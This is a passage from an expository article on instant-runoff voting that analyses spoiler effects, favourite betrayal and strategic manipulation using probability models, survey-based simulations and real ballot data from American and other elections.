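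These conditions rule out betrayal without a spoiler in a race between two large parties and a minor candidate with a few per cent of the vote. A finishes the first count ahead of C but with less than a third of the first preferences, so B must have more than a third. A therefore starts behind B and wins on C's transfers. For that to give A a majority, A and C together need more than half of the first preferences, so A has more than a quarter and C more than a sixth.

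Of the eight types of three-candidate election, types 3a to 4b are those where IRV has a spoiler, and some voters can always gain by betrayal in them. No voters can gain by betrayal in types 1a and 1b, where the Condorcet winner leads on first preferences, because the leader among three candidates has at least a third of first preferences. In types 2a and 2b, where the Condorcet winner is second on first preferences, some voters can gain by betrayal in some elections but not in others.

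### Super Condorcet winners

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, shows that no group of voters can gain by voting insincerely if there is a super Condorcet winner, however many candidates are running. A super Condorcet winner is a candidate who has more than an equal share of first preferences in every subset of candidates that includes them, counted after everyone outside the subset is deleted from the ballots. The candidate needs more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, more than a quarter against any three, and so on.

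A super Condorcet winner always wins under IRV, and no group of voters can change its ballots to elect someone whom all its members prefer to that winner.

Let W be the super Condorcet winner. If everyone votes sincerely, W has more than an equal share of the ballots in every round. The candidate in last place cannot have more than an equal share, so W is never eliminated.

Now suppose that a group misreports and elects D, whom all its members prefer to W. Then W must drop out in some round while D is still in the race. The voters who truly like W best among the candidates left in that round prefer W to D, so none of them is in the group, and all of their ballots still count for W. W therefore still has more than an equal share of the votes and cannot be last, so the group cannot elect D.

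The group can move votes between W's rivals but cannot take any from W. Leaving candidates unranked does not help either, because it only reduces the number of ballots W's rivals share.

With three candidates, the condition for no group of voters to gain by misreporting their preferences is that the winner has more than a third of the first preferences and would beat both rivals head-to-head. Florida in 2000 would probably have met this condition under IRV. Gore had just over 49 per cent of the votes cast for Bush, Gore and Nader, and he would have beaten both rivals if enough of Nader's supporters had preferred him to Bush. Nader's supporters, like voters in any election that meets the condition, could then have safely ranked their favourite first.

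The full test grows quickly with the number of candidates, from 7 subsets to check per candidate when four stand to 15 when five stand. A simpler sufficient test works for any number. A candidate who has more than a third of the first preferences and would beat every rival head-to-head is a super Condorcet winner. Removing rivals never reduces the candidate's total, so their share stays above a third in every subset of three or more, and the head-to-head wins meet the condition for pairs.

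Durand notes that the theorem also holds for several methods related to IRV, including Condorcet-IRV, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the IRV count.

### Why the condition is sufficient but not necessary

Some elections have no super Condorcet winner but still give no group a way to gain. Suppose the push-over election is unchanged except that A's 31 supporters rank C second instead of B. A still beats B by 60 to 40 after C drops out, and would still beat C by 71 to 29. But A is not a super Condorcet winner, because only 31 per cent of voters rank A first.

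B's supporters can still get A eliminated by ranking C first, but A's ballots then move to C. If three of them do this, C, their last choice, wins by 63 to 37. C's supporters cannot gain either, because nobody else prefers C to A and their own 29 ballots are too few to lift C above A. No group can get a result it prefers, even though A has less than a third of the first choices.

In this election, a compromise fails because too few voters are willing to help, and a push-over fails because of the second choices of A's supporters. When A has less than a third of the first preferences, those second choices alone cannot block both strategies, because if enough supporters rank A-C-B to prevent a push-over, too few rank A-B-C to prevent a compromise by themselves. Something else must then stop the compromise, such as a shortage of voters who prefer C to A.

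Such exceptions seem unusual. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that they become vanishingly rare in large electorates when voters rank the candidates at random, with all rankings equally likely. Durand finds few of them in sets of real ballots, most of which have a super Condorcet winner.

### How many voters must switch, and what happens if too many do

A group that could gain by ranking C first gains only if the right number of its members do so. The table shows what happens in the three main examples as more of them rank C first. In the 100-voter election, Right is A, Left is B and Centre is C. The numbers missing from the table produce ties.

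| Election and voters who switch | Number who switch | Winner | Winner's place on these voters' true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-voter election: 35 Left voters | 0 to 4 | Right | last |
| | 5 to 35 | Centre | second |
| Push-over election: 40 B-A-C voters | 0 or 1 | A | second |
| | 3 to 8 | B | first |
| | 10 to 20 | A | second |
| | 22 to 40 | C | last |
| Compromise election: 15 B-C-A voters | 0 | A | last |
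| | 2 to 10 | C | second |
| | 12 to 15 | A | last |

The Left voters have the simplest task, because their strategy works if five or more of them switch. Durand calls this unison manipulation, meaning that it succeeds even if all interested voters cast the same ballot. Campaigners could give everyone the same instruction, however many were likely to follow it.

In the other two elections some, but not all, of the supporters must switch, because B has to stay ahead of A. If ten or more of B's supporters switch in the push-over election, B drops out first. If at least 22 switch, C wins outright. In an electorate of 100,000 with the same proportions, between 2,001 and 8,999 of B's 40,000 supporters would have to rank C first. A campaign would have to ask some of its supporters to rank a rival first and the others not to.

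Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, call a strategic vote unsafe if voters with the same preferences and the same incentive can end up with a worse winner than if they had all voted sincerely. One way this happens is "overshooting", when too many of them switch. Their analysis assumes that all other voters are sincere. Under that assumption, the push-over by B-A-C voters is unsafe, because if 22 of them switch, their last choice wins instead of their second.

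With three candidates, compromising is always safe in this sense. Voters compromise because the sincere winner is their last choice, so no other result can be worse for them. Slinko and White call this an "escape". If 12 of the B-C-A voters in the compromise election switch, the result is the same as if they had voted sincerely. The same holds under plurality, where Slinko and White regard a Nader supporter's vote for Gore in 2000 as safe, although too few Nader supporters voted that way.

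### What the voters need to know

This kind of safety depends on knowing how everybody else will vote, because a compromise can do harm if the voters are wrong about who would win. Suppose that two of the 12 Centre voters who rank Right second in the 100-voter election instead rank Left second. Left then wins the final round by 51 to 49. If five Left voters still expect to lose and rank Centre first, Left drops out and they get their second choice, Centre, instead of their favourite.

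To decide whether to compromise in a spoiler election, voters need to know whether their favourite would lose the final round to A and whether C would beat A head-to-head. Pollsters can find out both by asking about pairs of candidates, unless the contests are close. The exact number of other voters who switch doesn't matter, as long as enough do.

A push-over requires much more information. The voters must know that A is only slightly ahead of C, that A has less than a third of the first preferences, that A's supporters rank B second, and roughly how many other B supporters will switch. In the push-over election, A leads C by two percentage points, a gap too small for an ordinary opinion poll to measure reliably. If the voters are right about the first preferences but wrong about the second choices of A's supporters, three switches elect C, as in the altered election where no gain is available.

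C's real supporters in the push-over election prefer A to B, so they have a reason to stop the plan, and they can do so by compromising if they notice it in time. If three of B's supporters rank C first, C has 32 first preferences and A has 31. If one C-A-B voter then ranks A first, the totals are reversed, C is eliminated and A still wins.

With many candidates, the right strategy is also hard to compute. De Panafieu and colleagues cite a 1991 proof by Bartholdi and Orlin that deciding whether an IRV election is open to manipulation is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The best exact method they cite takes time proportional to the number of orders in which candidates could drop out, which is 6 for three candidates and more than 3.6 million for ten. In a three-candidate race the strategy is easy to compute, and the main obstacles are information and coordination.

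For these reasons, even when a group could have gained by voting differently, it may not have been realistic for anyone to organise it. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, distinguishes two interpretations of a manipulable election. Before the vote, it is vulnerable to strategic voting, and afterwards it causes regret among sincere voters who learn that a different ballot would have served them better. De Panafieu and colleagues consider regret the better interpretation in large electorates, where coordination is hard.

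After a spoiler election, Left's supporters have particular reason to regret not compromising, because once the ballots are public they can see what five of them could have achieved by doing so. Before the election, a single voter's expected gain from compromising depends on how likely each close contest is, which researchers have estimated from surveys.

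## What probability models predict

The conditions in the last two sections determine whether a given set of ballots has a spoiler or rewards betrayal, so how often either happens depends on which sets of ballots occur. One way to estimate the frequency is to generate many random elections from a probability model and count those that meet the conditions. The estimate depends heavily on the model. With three candidates, estimates from common models of the share of IRV elections with a spoiler range from 9 to 19 per cent.

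### Three ways to generate an election

Under impartial culture (IC), each voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. In a large electorate these random choices average out, so the candidates nearly tie. With three candidates and a million voters, each candidate's share of first preferences will typically be within a tenth of a percentage point of one third, and every head-to-head contest will be just as close to 50–50.

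Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) makes every division of the voters among the rankings equally likely, so lopsided elections are common. McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, give the probability of a different voting paradox under IAC as 7/96 in all elections and 7/54 in elections where no candidate has a majority of first preferences. The paradox cannot occur when a candidate has a majority, so the ratio of the two probabilities, 56.25 per cent, is the share of IAC elections with no majority candidate.

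In the one-dimensional model, voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, three candidates take random positions on it, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. In half of these elections, one candidate has a majority of first preferences.

Under IC, voters have no shared opinions, so no candidate is popular and there are no parties. IAC allows popular candidates but no connection between candidates, so people who rank a left-wing candidate first are, on average, as likely to rank the right-wing candidate second as the centrist. The one-dimensional model includes that connection, but its candidates have no personal qualities, its voters care about only one question, and neither group forms clusters. In all three models, voters rank every candidate sincerely, and the same candidates stand under any voting rule.

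Neither IC nor IAC gives a worst-case estimate for spoilers under IRV, although McCune and Wilson regard both models as generally useful for this purpose because they tend to make paradoxes look more common than they are. Their example is the Condorcet cycle, which occurs in 6.25 per cent of three-candidate IAC elections and almost never in real ones.

### Spoiler rates with three candidates

The fullest set of figures comes from the mathematician Warren D. Smith, a critic of IRV who campaigns for range voting. For *3-Candidate Instant Runoff Voting* (2010), he generated 250 billion elections under each model and recorded which of ten phenomena occurred in each election. The percentages below come from adding up the relevant combinations of those phenomena.

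| | IC | IAC | One-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality has a spoiler | 30.9 | 17.4 | 38.9 |
| IRV has a spoiler | 12.2 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| – from a centre squeeze | 3.38 | 2.95 | 19.44 |
| – from a Condorcet cycle | 8.77 | 6.25 | 0 |
| IRV has a spoiler, counting only elections with no first-preference majority | 12.2 | 16.4 | 38.9 |

Smith does not list the plurality rate but explains how to calculate it, by adding the share of elections where plurality and IRV elect different candidates to the share where both elect the same candidate but that candidate is not the Condorcet winner. Under IAC these shares are 12.33 and 5.03 per cent, for a total of 17.36 per cent. The first share matches an exact value of 71/576 from earlier literature, and McCune and Wilson's results imply the same figure.

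With these numbers, IRV cuts plurality's spoiler rate by a factor of 2.5 under IC, 1.9 under IAC and 2.0 on the line. A team of mathematicians who simulated 60 million elections and analysed some 2,000 real ones wrote in the Milwaukee Independent that plurality produced a spoiler "up to 15 times more often" than ranked-choice voting. That figure is a maximum, and the ratios from all three models are much lower with three candidates.

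With three candidates, IRV has a spoiler only when there is a squeeze or a cycle, so its spoiler rate is the sum of their rates. Cycles cause about 70 per cent of the spoilers under IC and IAC and none on the line. But cycles are rare in real elections, and when one occurs, any rule that decides two-candidate races by majority has a spoiler. Much of the risk under IC and IAC is therefore of little use for judging IRV.

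If cycles are excluded, as they also are under Holliday and Pacuit's stricter definition, the spoiler rate under IC falls to 3.4 per cent for IRV and 22.1 per cent for plurality. Under IAC, it falls to 3.0 and 11.1 per cent. IRV then has a spoiler about a sixth as often as plurality under IC and about a quarter as often under IAC. In the one-dimensional model, excluding cycles changes neither method's rate, and IRV still has half as many spoilers as plurality.

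The important difference between the models is in the centre squeeze, which is roughly six times as common on the line as under IC or IAC. Under IC, a candidate with few first preferences also tends to do badly head-to-head, since the same ballots count towards both, so a Condorcet winner is not usually in last place. On the line, the two outer candidates are on average half the line apart, and the middle candidate gets the voters in half of that gap. The middle candidate therefore averages 25 per cent of first preferences, against 37.5 per cent for each of the outer two, yet is the Condorcet winner whenever neither of them has a majority.

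Smith emphasises the elections where IRV and plurality elect different people, which IRV's supporters like to cite. Among these, IRV has a spoiler in 23.3 per cent under IC, 33.8 per cent under IAC and 22.2 per cent on the line. These high rates count against any claim that IRV has fixed an election just because it changed the winner. But plurality has a spoiler in all of these elections, so IRV removes the problem in 66 to 78 per cent of them, depending on the model.

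The comparison with plurality also assumes the same candidates and rankings under both systems. Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, point out that plurality tends to push voters and candidates towards two-way races, because people do not want to waste their votes. If a centrist stands only because IRV is in use and is then squeezed out, the race under plurality would often have had no centrist at all. None of the three models can represent this difference in who stands.

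### Two figures that are too high

Smith's website also has two other numbers that do not fit the table. One is on an older page, *Probabilities of "favorite-betrayal lesser-evil" (FBLE) situations in 3-candidate ranked-ballot elections*, which reports that voters can gain by betraying their favourite for a "lesser evil" in 19.6 per cent of IRV elections under IC.

In the derivation, B has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated, leaving A and C in the final round. Voters who rank the candidates C-B-A can put B first instead. Under IC there are always enough of them to save B, so switching succeeds if B would beat A. The probability that B would beat A is arctan(1/√2)/π, or 19.6 per cent.

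In this scenario A is supposed to beat C in the final round, but none of the inequalities in the calculation requires it. Without that requirement, A loses to C half the time, and in those cases the C-B-A voters would be deserting a favourite who was about to be elected.

Adding the requirement lowers the probability, because the winner of the final round is harder to beat than the loser. The last-placed candidate would beat the winner in 12.2 per cent of elections, which is the figure in Smith's table, and the loser in 27.0 per cent. The average of the two is 19.6 per cent. The older page also gives 20.2 per cent for IAC, whereas Smith's table gives 9.2 per cent.

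Smith (2016), in *Does IRV reduce chance of "spoiled election" versus plain plurality voting?*, concluded that spoiled three-candidate elections are between 2.00 and 4.54 times rarer under IRV than under plurality, depending on the model. The 4.54 figure comes from simulations using the impartial anonymous culture (IAC) model, in which about 9.03 per cent of elections had a spoiler under IRV and 40.97 per cent under plurality. Smith's rates for the impartial culture (IC) and line models match those in the 2010 table.

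The figure of 40.97 per cent cannot be right. When plurality has a spoiler, either IRV elects a different candidate or IRV has a spoiler too. Under IAC the two rules elect different candidates in 12.3 per cent of elections and IRV has a spoiler in about 9 per cent, so plurality can have one in at most about 21.5 per cent. The table's figure of 17.4 per cent is within that limit, and the correct ratio of plurality's spoiler rate to IRV's is about 1.9. The ratio then ranges from 1.9 to 2.5, and IRV's advantage is smallest under IAC, where it had appeared largest.

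### How often betrayal would pay

Some voters can gain by betraying their favourite even when there is no spoiler, so the true rate of opportunities for betrayal is higher than 12.2 per cent. De Panafieu and colleagues calculated a 16.9 per cent probability that some group could manipulate a large three-candidate IRV election under IC. With three candidates, manipulation by a group always means favourite betrayal.

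In a large impartial culture (IC) electorate, some group can almost always gain if there is no super Condorcet winner, and no group can if there is one. The probability that some group can gain is therefore approximately the probability that no super Condorcet winner exists.

With three candidates, a candidate must pass three tests: beat one rival, beat the other, and have more than a third of first preferences. In a large electorate the three margins behave like normally distributed variables. The two head-to-head margins have a correlation of 1/3 with each other, and each has a correlation of 1/√2 with the first-preference margin. The probability that all three are positive is

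1/8 + [arcsin(1/3) + 2 arcsin(1/√2)] / 4π = 0.277.

At most one of the three candidates can pass, so the probability that one does is the sum of their individual probabilities, 83.1 per cent. The probability that none passes is 16.9 per cent.

Smith's table lets us split this figure into three parts. A spoiler is present in 12.16 per cent of elections. In another 3.07 per cent there is no spoiler, but the runner-up's supporters could win by a push-over. The remaining 1.65 per cent or so are elections like the compromise example in the last section, where voters knock out the Condorcet winner to get their second choice.

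The push-over strategy can also work when candidates are placed on a line. Suppose candidates A, B and C stand at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and have 45, 30 and 25 per cent of first preferences. C is eliminated, and B beats A by 55 to 45. If 6 per cent of the electorate, all supporters of A, rank C first instead, the totals become 39, 30 and 31. B is then eliminated, B's ballots split evenly between A and C, and A wins by 54 to 46.

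Applying the exact conditions from the last section to three randomly placed candidates shows that this kind of opportunity exists, without a spoiler, in 5 elections out of 108, or 4.6 per cent. Together with the 19.4 per cent that have a spoiler, betrayal could pay in 24.1 per cent of elections on the line. (Smith's table has no push-overs on the line because it counts only those in which voters lower their favourite without reordering the other two.)

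In three-candidate IRV, the spoiler rate when voters and candidates are placed on a line is higher than the rate of all kinds of favourite betrayal combined under impartial culture (IC), so IC is not a worst case. De Panafieu and colleagues call IC unrealistic but use it because researchers widely treat it as one.

### More candidates

Under IC, the chance that some group could manipulate an IRV election rises quickly with the number of candidates.

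| Candidates | Manipulable IRV elections, per cent |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 34.7 |
| 5 | 49.9 |
| 6 | 62.2 |
| 8 | 78.5 |
| 10 | 88.0 |
| 12 | 93.3 |
| 14 | 96.2 |

De Panafieu and colleagues calculated these limits by numerical integration and checked the theory against simulations with 100,000 elections per point. A super Condorcet winner must pass a test for every group of rivals, so the number of tests rises from 3 with three candidates to 8,191 with fourteen. In an electorate where every contest is nearly tied, few candidates pass them all, and the rate tends to 100 per cent as the number of candidates grows. For four or more candidates, these figures are upper limits for favourite betrayal.

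Other rules do far worse on this test. Under plurality, the probability of manipulation tends to 100 per cent with only three candidates. The winner has about a third of the vote, but about half of the voters prefer any given rival to the winner and can unite behind that candidate.

The two-round system, in which the top two candidates go to a runoff, matches IRV with three candidates, but with four or more, the rate at which groups of voters can manipulate it tends to 100 per cent. Suppose that W wins a four-candidate election with about 25 per cent in the first round, and that half of the voters prefer X to W. If 70 per cent of that half vote for X and 30 per cent for a decoy, Y, then X has 35 per cent, Y 27.5, W 25 and the fourth candidate 12.5. W misses the runoff, and X beats Y with nearly 52 per cent.

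The same plan fails under IRV. The fourth candidate drops out first, and two thirds of that candidate's ballots go to W, because the voters still backing the fourth candidate all prefer W to X. W then has 33.3 per cent, X has 35 and Y has 31.7, so Y, the decoy, drops out and W wins the final round.

Successful manipulations of IRV under IC need few voters because the candidates' vote totals are nearly tied. The number who must switch grows only slightly faster than the square root of the electorate, so their share of all voters shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. These near-ties also make the IC figures a poor guide to elections that are not close.

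Spoilers also become more common as the number of candidates grows. Smith argued in 2016 that the chance of at least one spoiler approaches 100 per cent in all three models, under both plurality and IRV. With many candidates under IC, plurality's top two are so close that removing almost any minor candidate has about an even chance of reversing their order.

For IRV the argument is less direct. If all but a small random selection of the candidates are removed one at a time, the winner will almost certainly have changed by the end, so at least one single withdrawal must have changed the winner. Every reduced election is itself a random election from the same model, so such withdrawals must be common in elections with many candidates. Smith says that this is not a full proof, and does not know whether IRV keeps its advantage over plurality for every number of candidates. Few single-winner elections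 have more than four serious contenders, so the limit for many candidates matters less than the rise from three to five.

### What a slight lean towards one ranking changes

IRV's high manipulation rates under IC depend on a perfect balance of opinion. Durand studied what happens without that balance, using a model called the perturbed culture. Each voter has probability θ of holding the same fixed ranking and otherwise picks a ranking at random. The model is identical to IC when θ is zero and gives all voters the same ranking when θ is one.

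Plurality first. In a large electorate with m candidates, candidate 1 gets a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the votes. The voters who prefer some other candidate, c, to candidate 1 all belong to the random group, and half of that group does, which comes to (1 − θ)/2. If they all vote for c, they win when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m, which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

The threshold is 1/7 with three candidates, 1/5 with four and 3/13 with five, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of candidates grows. As the electorate grows, the probability that a group can manipulate a plurality election tends to 100 per cent below the threshold and to zero above it. With three candidates, voters in a large electorate therefore need a common lean of more than 14 per cent towards a single ranking before it becomes unlikely that any group could do better by voting insincerely.

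Under IRV the threshold is zero for any number of candidates. In any group of k candidates that includes candidate 1, candidate 1 ranks first on every ballot with the fixed ranking and on an average of one in k of the random ballots. Its expected share is therefore θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is more than 1/k whenever θ is above zero. This makes candidate 1 a super Condorcet winner in expectation, and in a large enough electorate the random variation is too small to change that.

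The number of voters needed for the lean to dominate depends on θ. With three candidates and a lean of 1 per cent, candidate 1's expected share in each head-to-head contest is 50.5 per cent. With a million voters, the typical random error in that share is 0.05 percentage points, so the lean almost always decides the result. With a thousand voters, the error is about 1.6 points, and the election is nearly the same as one under IC.

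The result explains why IRV resists manipulation so much better than plurality when opinion gathers around one popular candidate, but it does not cover opinion that gathers in opposing camps. Suppose that 30 per cent of voters rank Left, Centre, Right, another 30 per cent rank the reverse, 10 per cent put Centre first, and the other 30 per cent rank the candidates at random. Centre beats each rival head to head by about 55 to 45 but has only 20 per cent of first preferences, so IRV eliminates Centre. As the electorate grows, this elimination becomes more certain, and the probability that some voters could gain by betrayal tends to 100 per cent.

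### Elections built from survey data

How often a squeeze occurs thus depends on how voters and candidates are spread. In a simple model by Atkinson and Ganz, one candidate always stands at the median voter's position, and two others come one from the left half of the electorate and one from the right. The median candidate would beat either rival head-to-head, but if voters are spread evenly, IRV eliminates that candidate in two thirds of elections. This is much more than the 19.4 per cent in the table, because the median candidate in this model always has a rival on each side.

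Polarisation both hurts and helps the median candidate in this model. Voters who move outwards become more likely to prefer a partisan to the median candidate. But the partisan candidates come from the same population, so they move outwards too and leave more room in the middle. The median candidate gains if only the already extreme voters become more extreme, but Atkinson and Ganz find that the median candidate generally loses if moderate voters move outwards as well.

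To find out which American states resemble which case, *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) used a sample of more than 50,000 voters from the Cooperative Election Study. It placed each state's voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5, with strong Democrats and Republicans at the two ends, weaker partisans and leaners closer in, and people who identified with neither party in the middle. In each simulated election, four randomly drawn voters became the candidates, and everyone ranked them by distance. Foley's summary of the draft on Election Law Blog gives 250,000 elections for each state, while McCune and colleagues give 100,000.

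In every state, IRV winners were further from the median voter on average than the winners under a Condorcet method, and the gap was much larger in polarised states. When voters and candidates are placed on a line, the Condorcet winner is the candidate closest to the median voter, so the gap comes entirely from elections in which IRV elected someone else. The study's main measure is the distance, not the number of such elections.

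In *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, the research firm Mathematica used another survey, the American National Election Studies, to simulate more than half a million Senate elections. Only the Copeland rule, which elects whoever wins the most head-to-head contests, was robust to spoiler effects. Mathematica tested for these using a technical condition, "Local Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives", rather than by withdrawing one candidate, so the result is not directly comparable with Smith's rates.

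McCune and colleagues doubted that voters behave as Atkinson and colleagues assumed. They placed the same survey's respondents on a scale of seven groups instead of five, based on how liberal or conservative the respondents called themselves. This produced three clusters of voters in most states. They also made a two-cluster version by moving "middle of the road" voters towards the party they leaned to. Then they changed one assumption at a time, simulating 100,000 elections per state for each version, with 100,001 voters in each.

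For the two-cluster electorate and four candidates, the average distances from the median voter across the states were as follows.

| Assumption | Condorcet winner | IRV winner | How much further the IRV winner is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes and ranks all four | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Voters misjudge candidates' positions | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Voters with no candidate nearby stay at home | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
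| Randomly chosen voters rank only one or two | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Voters rank only candidates near them | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Misjudgement, abstention and ranking only nearby candidates together | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

The gap nearly closes when voters leave distant candidates off their ballots. McCune and colleagues set the cut-off distance so that about a third of ballots ranked only one candidate, in line with real American elections. When the same share of voters ranked only one candidate but were chosen at random, IRV winners were still 18 per cent further out. So who casts short ballots matters more than how many there are, but McCune and colleagues know of no thorough study of why people rank so few candidates.

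The IRV figure barely changes between the first row and the fifth, so the gap closes almost entirely because the Condorcet winners are further from the median voter. IRV's advantage over plurality also narrows. Plurality winners were 0.197 from the median voter when everyone ranked all four candidates. With all three changes together, they were 0.203 away, against 0.183 for IRV winners.

IRV and the Condorcet method can disagree often even when the average distances are similar. They elected different people about 35 per cent of the time in one set of simulated four-candidate elections in Michigan, with three clusters of voters and all three changes together. IRV's winners tended to be somewhat liberal or in the middle, while the Condorcet method's were more often somewhat conservative. More than 99 per cent of all the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, so in nearly all of these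 disagreements IRV failed to elect a candidate who would have beaten each of the others head-to-head on the ballots as cast.

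## What the ballots of real elections show

Spoilers have been much rarer in real IRV elections than in the models. Of 182 American elections that went past the first round, three (1.6 per cent) had a spoiler. In the models, between 12 and 39 per cent of elections without a first-round majority have one. Most real elections lack three candidates of similar strength, and the few that have them are much more likely to have a spoiler.

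Many election offices publish the ranking on every ballot, without the voter's name, so researchers can study spoilers and favourite betrayal directly. They can use a program to delete a candidate or change some of the rankings, then repeat the count to see who wins.

### How many elections had a spoiler

Graham-Squire and McCune collected the 182 elections, which date from 2004 to 2022. They left out every election in which one candidate had a majority of first preferences, because that candidate would win no matter who else withdrew. Of the 182 elections, 41 were in New York City, 32 in San Francisco, 26 in Minneapolis and 21 in Oakland, and most were for city offices. They deleted each losing candidate in turn and repeated the count. They also deleted groups of losing candidates, but in large fields they tried only pairs because there were too many larger groups to test. The 35 candidates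 for mayor of Minneapolis in 2013, for example, form billions of groups.

The three elections with a spoiler were the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, and a 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. In Burlington and Alaska, IRV eliminated a Condorcet winner. The Minneapolis election was the only one of the 182 without a Condorcet winner.

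The last three candidates in Minneapolis were Yusra Arab with 3,236 votes, Robin Worlobah with 2,879 and Cam Gordon with 2,800. Gordon was eliminated, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Without Arab in the race, Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, so Arab was a spoiler. Under Holliday and Pacuit's stricter definition Arab was not one, because Arab would have beaten Gordon head to head, by 4,324 to 4,099. By that definition, two of the 182 elections (1.1 per cent) had a spoiler.

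Three cases in 182 elections are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If those elections were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 5 per cent.

According to Graham-Squire and McCune's summary, McCune and Wilson's 2023 study found a spoiler in two of 170 elections, 147 of which are also among the 182 that Graham-Squire and McCune examined. McCune and Wilson also resampled the ballots to make many slightly different versions of the elections, and spoilers were rare in those too.

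*Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, by Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, compares IRV with plurality on the same ballots. They gathered 521 single-winner elections, 452 of them political and 69 from trade unions and similar organisations, and searched 444 elections for spoilers. They found 5 under IRV (1.1 per cent) and 29 under plurality (6.5 per cent). These figures count spoiler candidates, and plurality can have two in one race, as it would have had in Burlington. The 29 may therefore come from fewer than 29 elections, in which case IRV's advantage would be somewhat smaller than the sixfold one in the raw figures.

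On the same ballots, when there was a Condorcet winner, IRV elected that candidate in 98.4 per cent of the 521 elections and plurality did so in 91.3 per cent. Among the 69 elections from unions and similar bodies, the figures were 98.5 per cent for IRV and 81.8 per cent for plurality. Calia and colleagues suspect that the larger set has more elections with a clear favourite, whom any rule would elect. Their political elections include Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won easily after Bernie Sanders had withdrawn.

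Results from other countries are similar. Stephanopoulos's *Finding Condorcet* (2024) examined almost 200 foreign IRV races. It concluded that a Condorcet winner almost always exists and that IRV almost always elects that candidate.

The American studies use many of the same ballots, so together these studies are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be. Several drew on a public collection that FairVote created, and adding up their results would count Burlington several times.

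Spoilers are more common in elections for several seats. Brubach and McCune (2024), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, studied 999 Scottish local elections under the single transferable vote. In 49 of them (4.9 per cent), deleting a losing candidate changed the set of winners. Under Meek STV, a variant of the rule, this happened in 24.

### Which elections to count

The spoiler rate depends on which elections are counted. Graham-Squire and McCune say that at least 100 other American IRV elections had a first-round majority. Including them lowers the rate from 1.6 per cent to about 1 per cent or less, and including races with only two candidates would lower it further.

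This lower rate suits a city that wants to know how many of its elections would have a spoiler, but it greatly understates the risk in a race with three strong candidates. It also gives a council ward race the same weight as a statewide one, even though, as Graham-Squire and McCune note, Maine uses IRV to allocate its electoral votes for president.

The third candidate's share of first preferences strongly affects how easily they can be the Condorcet winner. Suppose that C comes last, A and B share the remaining first preferences equally, and everyone ranks all three. C then needs enough second preferences from A's supporters to beat B, and enough from B's supporters to beat A. If C has 10 per cent of first preferences, 89 per cent of each rival's supporters must rank C second. The requirement falls to 75 per cent if C has 20 per cent, and to 57 per cent if C has 30 per cent.

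British general elections provide many three-way contests for testing this. They use plurality, so voters mark only one candidate and their second choices have to be estimated. When the constituency results from 1992 to 2010 are sorted into the eight types of three-candidate election, 11.3 per cent of contests have a spoiler under plurality and 4.6 per cent under IRV. The rates rise steeply with the third candidate's share of the vote.

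| Third candidate's share | Contests with a plurality spoiler | Contests with an IRV spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 7% | none | none |
| About 7% to 10% | some | none |
| About 10% to 25% | about 5% to 15% | about 1% to 8% |
| Higher still | well above 50% | upwards of 50% |

IRV's advantage over plurality therefore shrinks in the closest contests, most of which have a spoiler under either rule. Spoiler rates also varied considerably between general elections and were exceptionally high in 2010.

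Under IRV, the spoiler would have been a Conservative in 2.8 per cent of the contests, a Labour candidate in 1.7 per cent and never a Liberal. Under plurality, Liberals were spoilers in 3.6 per cent. Liberals often came third, and the last of three candidates cannot be a spoiler under IRV. In most of the contests with a spoiler under IRV, the Liberal was probably the candidate who was eliminated but would have won if the spoiler had not run.

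American ballots fit the British pattern. The table gives the shares of the last three candidates in six elections and, in the last column, whether some voters could have gained by ranking another candidate above their favourite.

| Election | Shares of the last three candidates (%) | Spoiler | Strategy that would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | 37.3, 33.8, 28.9 | yes | compromise |
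| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | 40.2, 31.3, 28.5 | yes | compromise |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | 36.3, 32.3, 31.4 | yes | compromise, push-over |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | 41.2, 32.0, 26.9 | no | compromise |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | 38.5, 31.8, 29.6 | no | compromise, push-over |
| Alaska Senate District E, 2022 | 33.8, 33.1, 33.0 | no | none |

In all three elections with a spoiler, the third candidate had more than 28 per cent. Graham-Squire and McCune do not say how many of their 182 elections had a third candidate above that level. If there were 30, for example, the spoiler rate among them would be 10 per cent.

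The last row shows that a close race need not have a spoiler. McCune and Wilson (2025) give the ballots from this Alaska Senate race in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*. Cathy Giessel had 5,653 first preferences, Roger Holland 5,535 and Roselynn Cacy 5,521. Cacy was eliminated, and Giessel beat Holland by 7,883 to 5,953. Giessel would also have beaten Cacy head to head, by 8,258 to 5,762.

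The race was nearly a three-way tie in first preferences. Giessel won both head-to-head contests easily because most of Holland's supporters who ranked a second candidate chose Giessel, and so did most of Cacy's. Giessel also had 83 votes more than a third of the total, which made Giessel a super Condorcet winner, so no group of voters could have gained by misreporting their rankings.

### How often voters could have gained by betrayal

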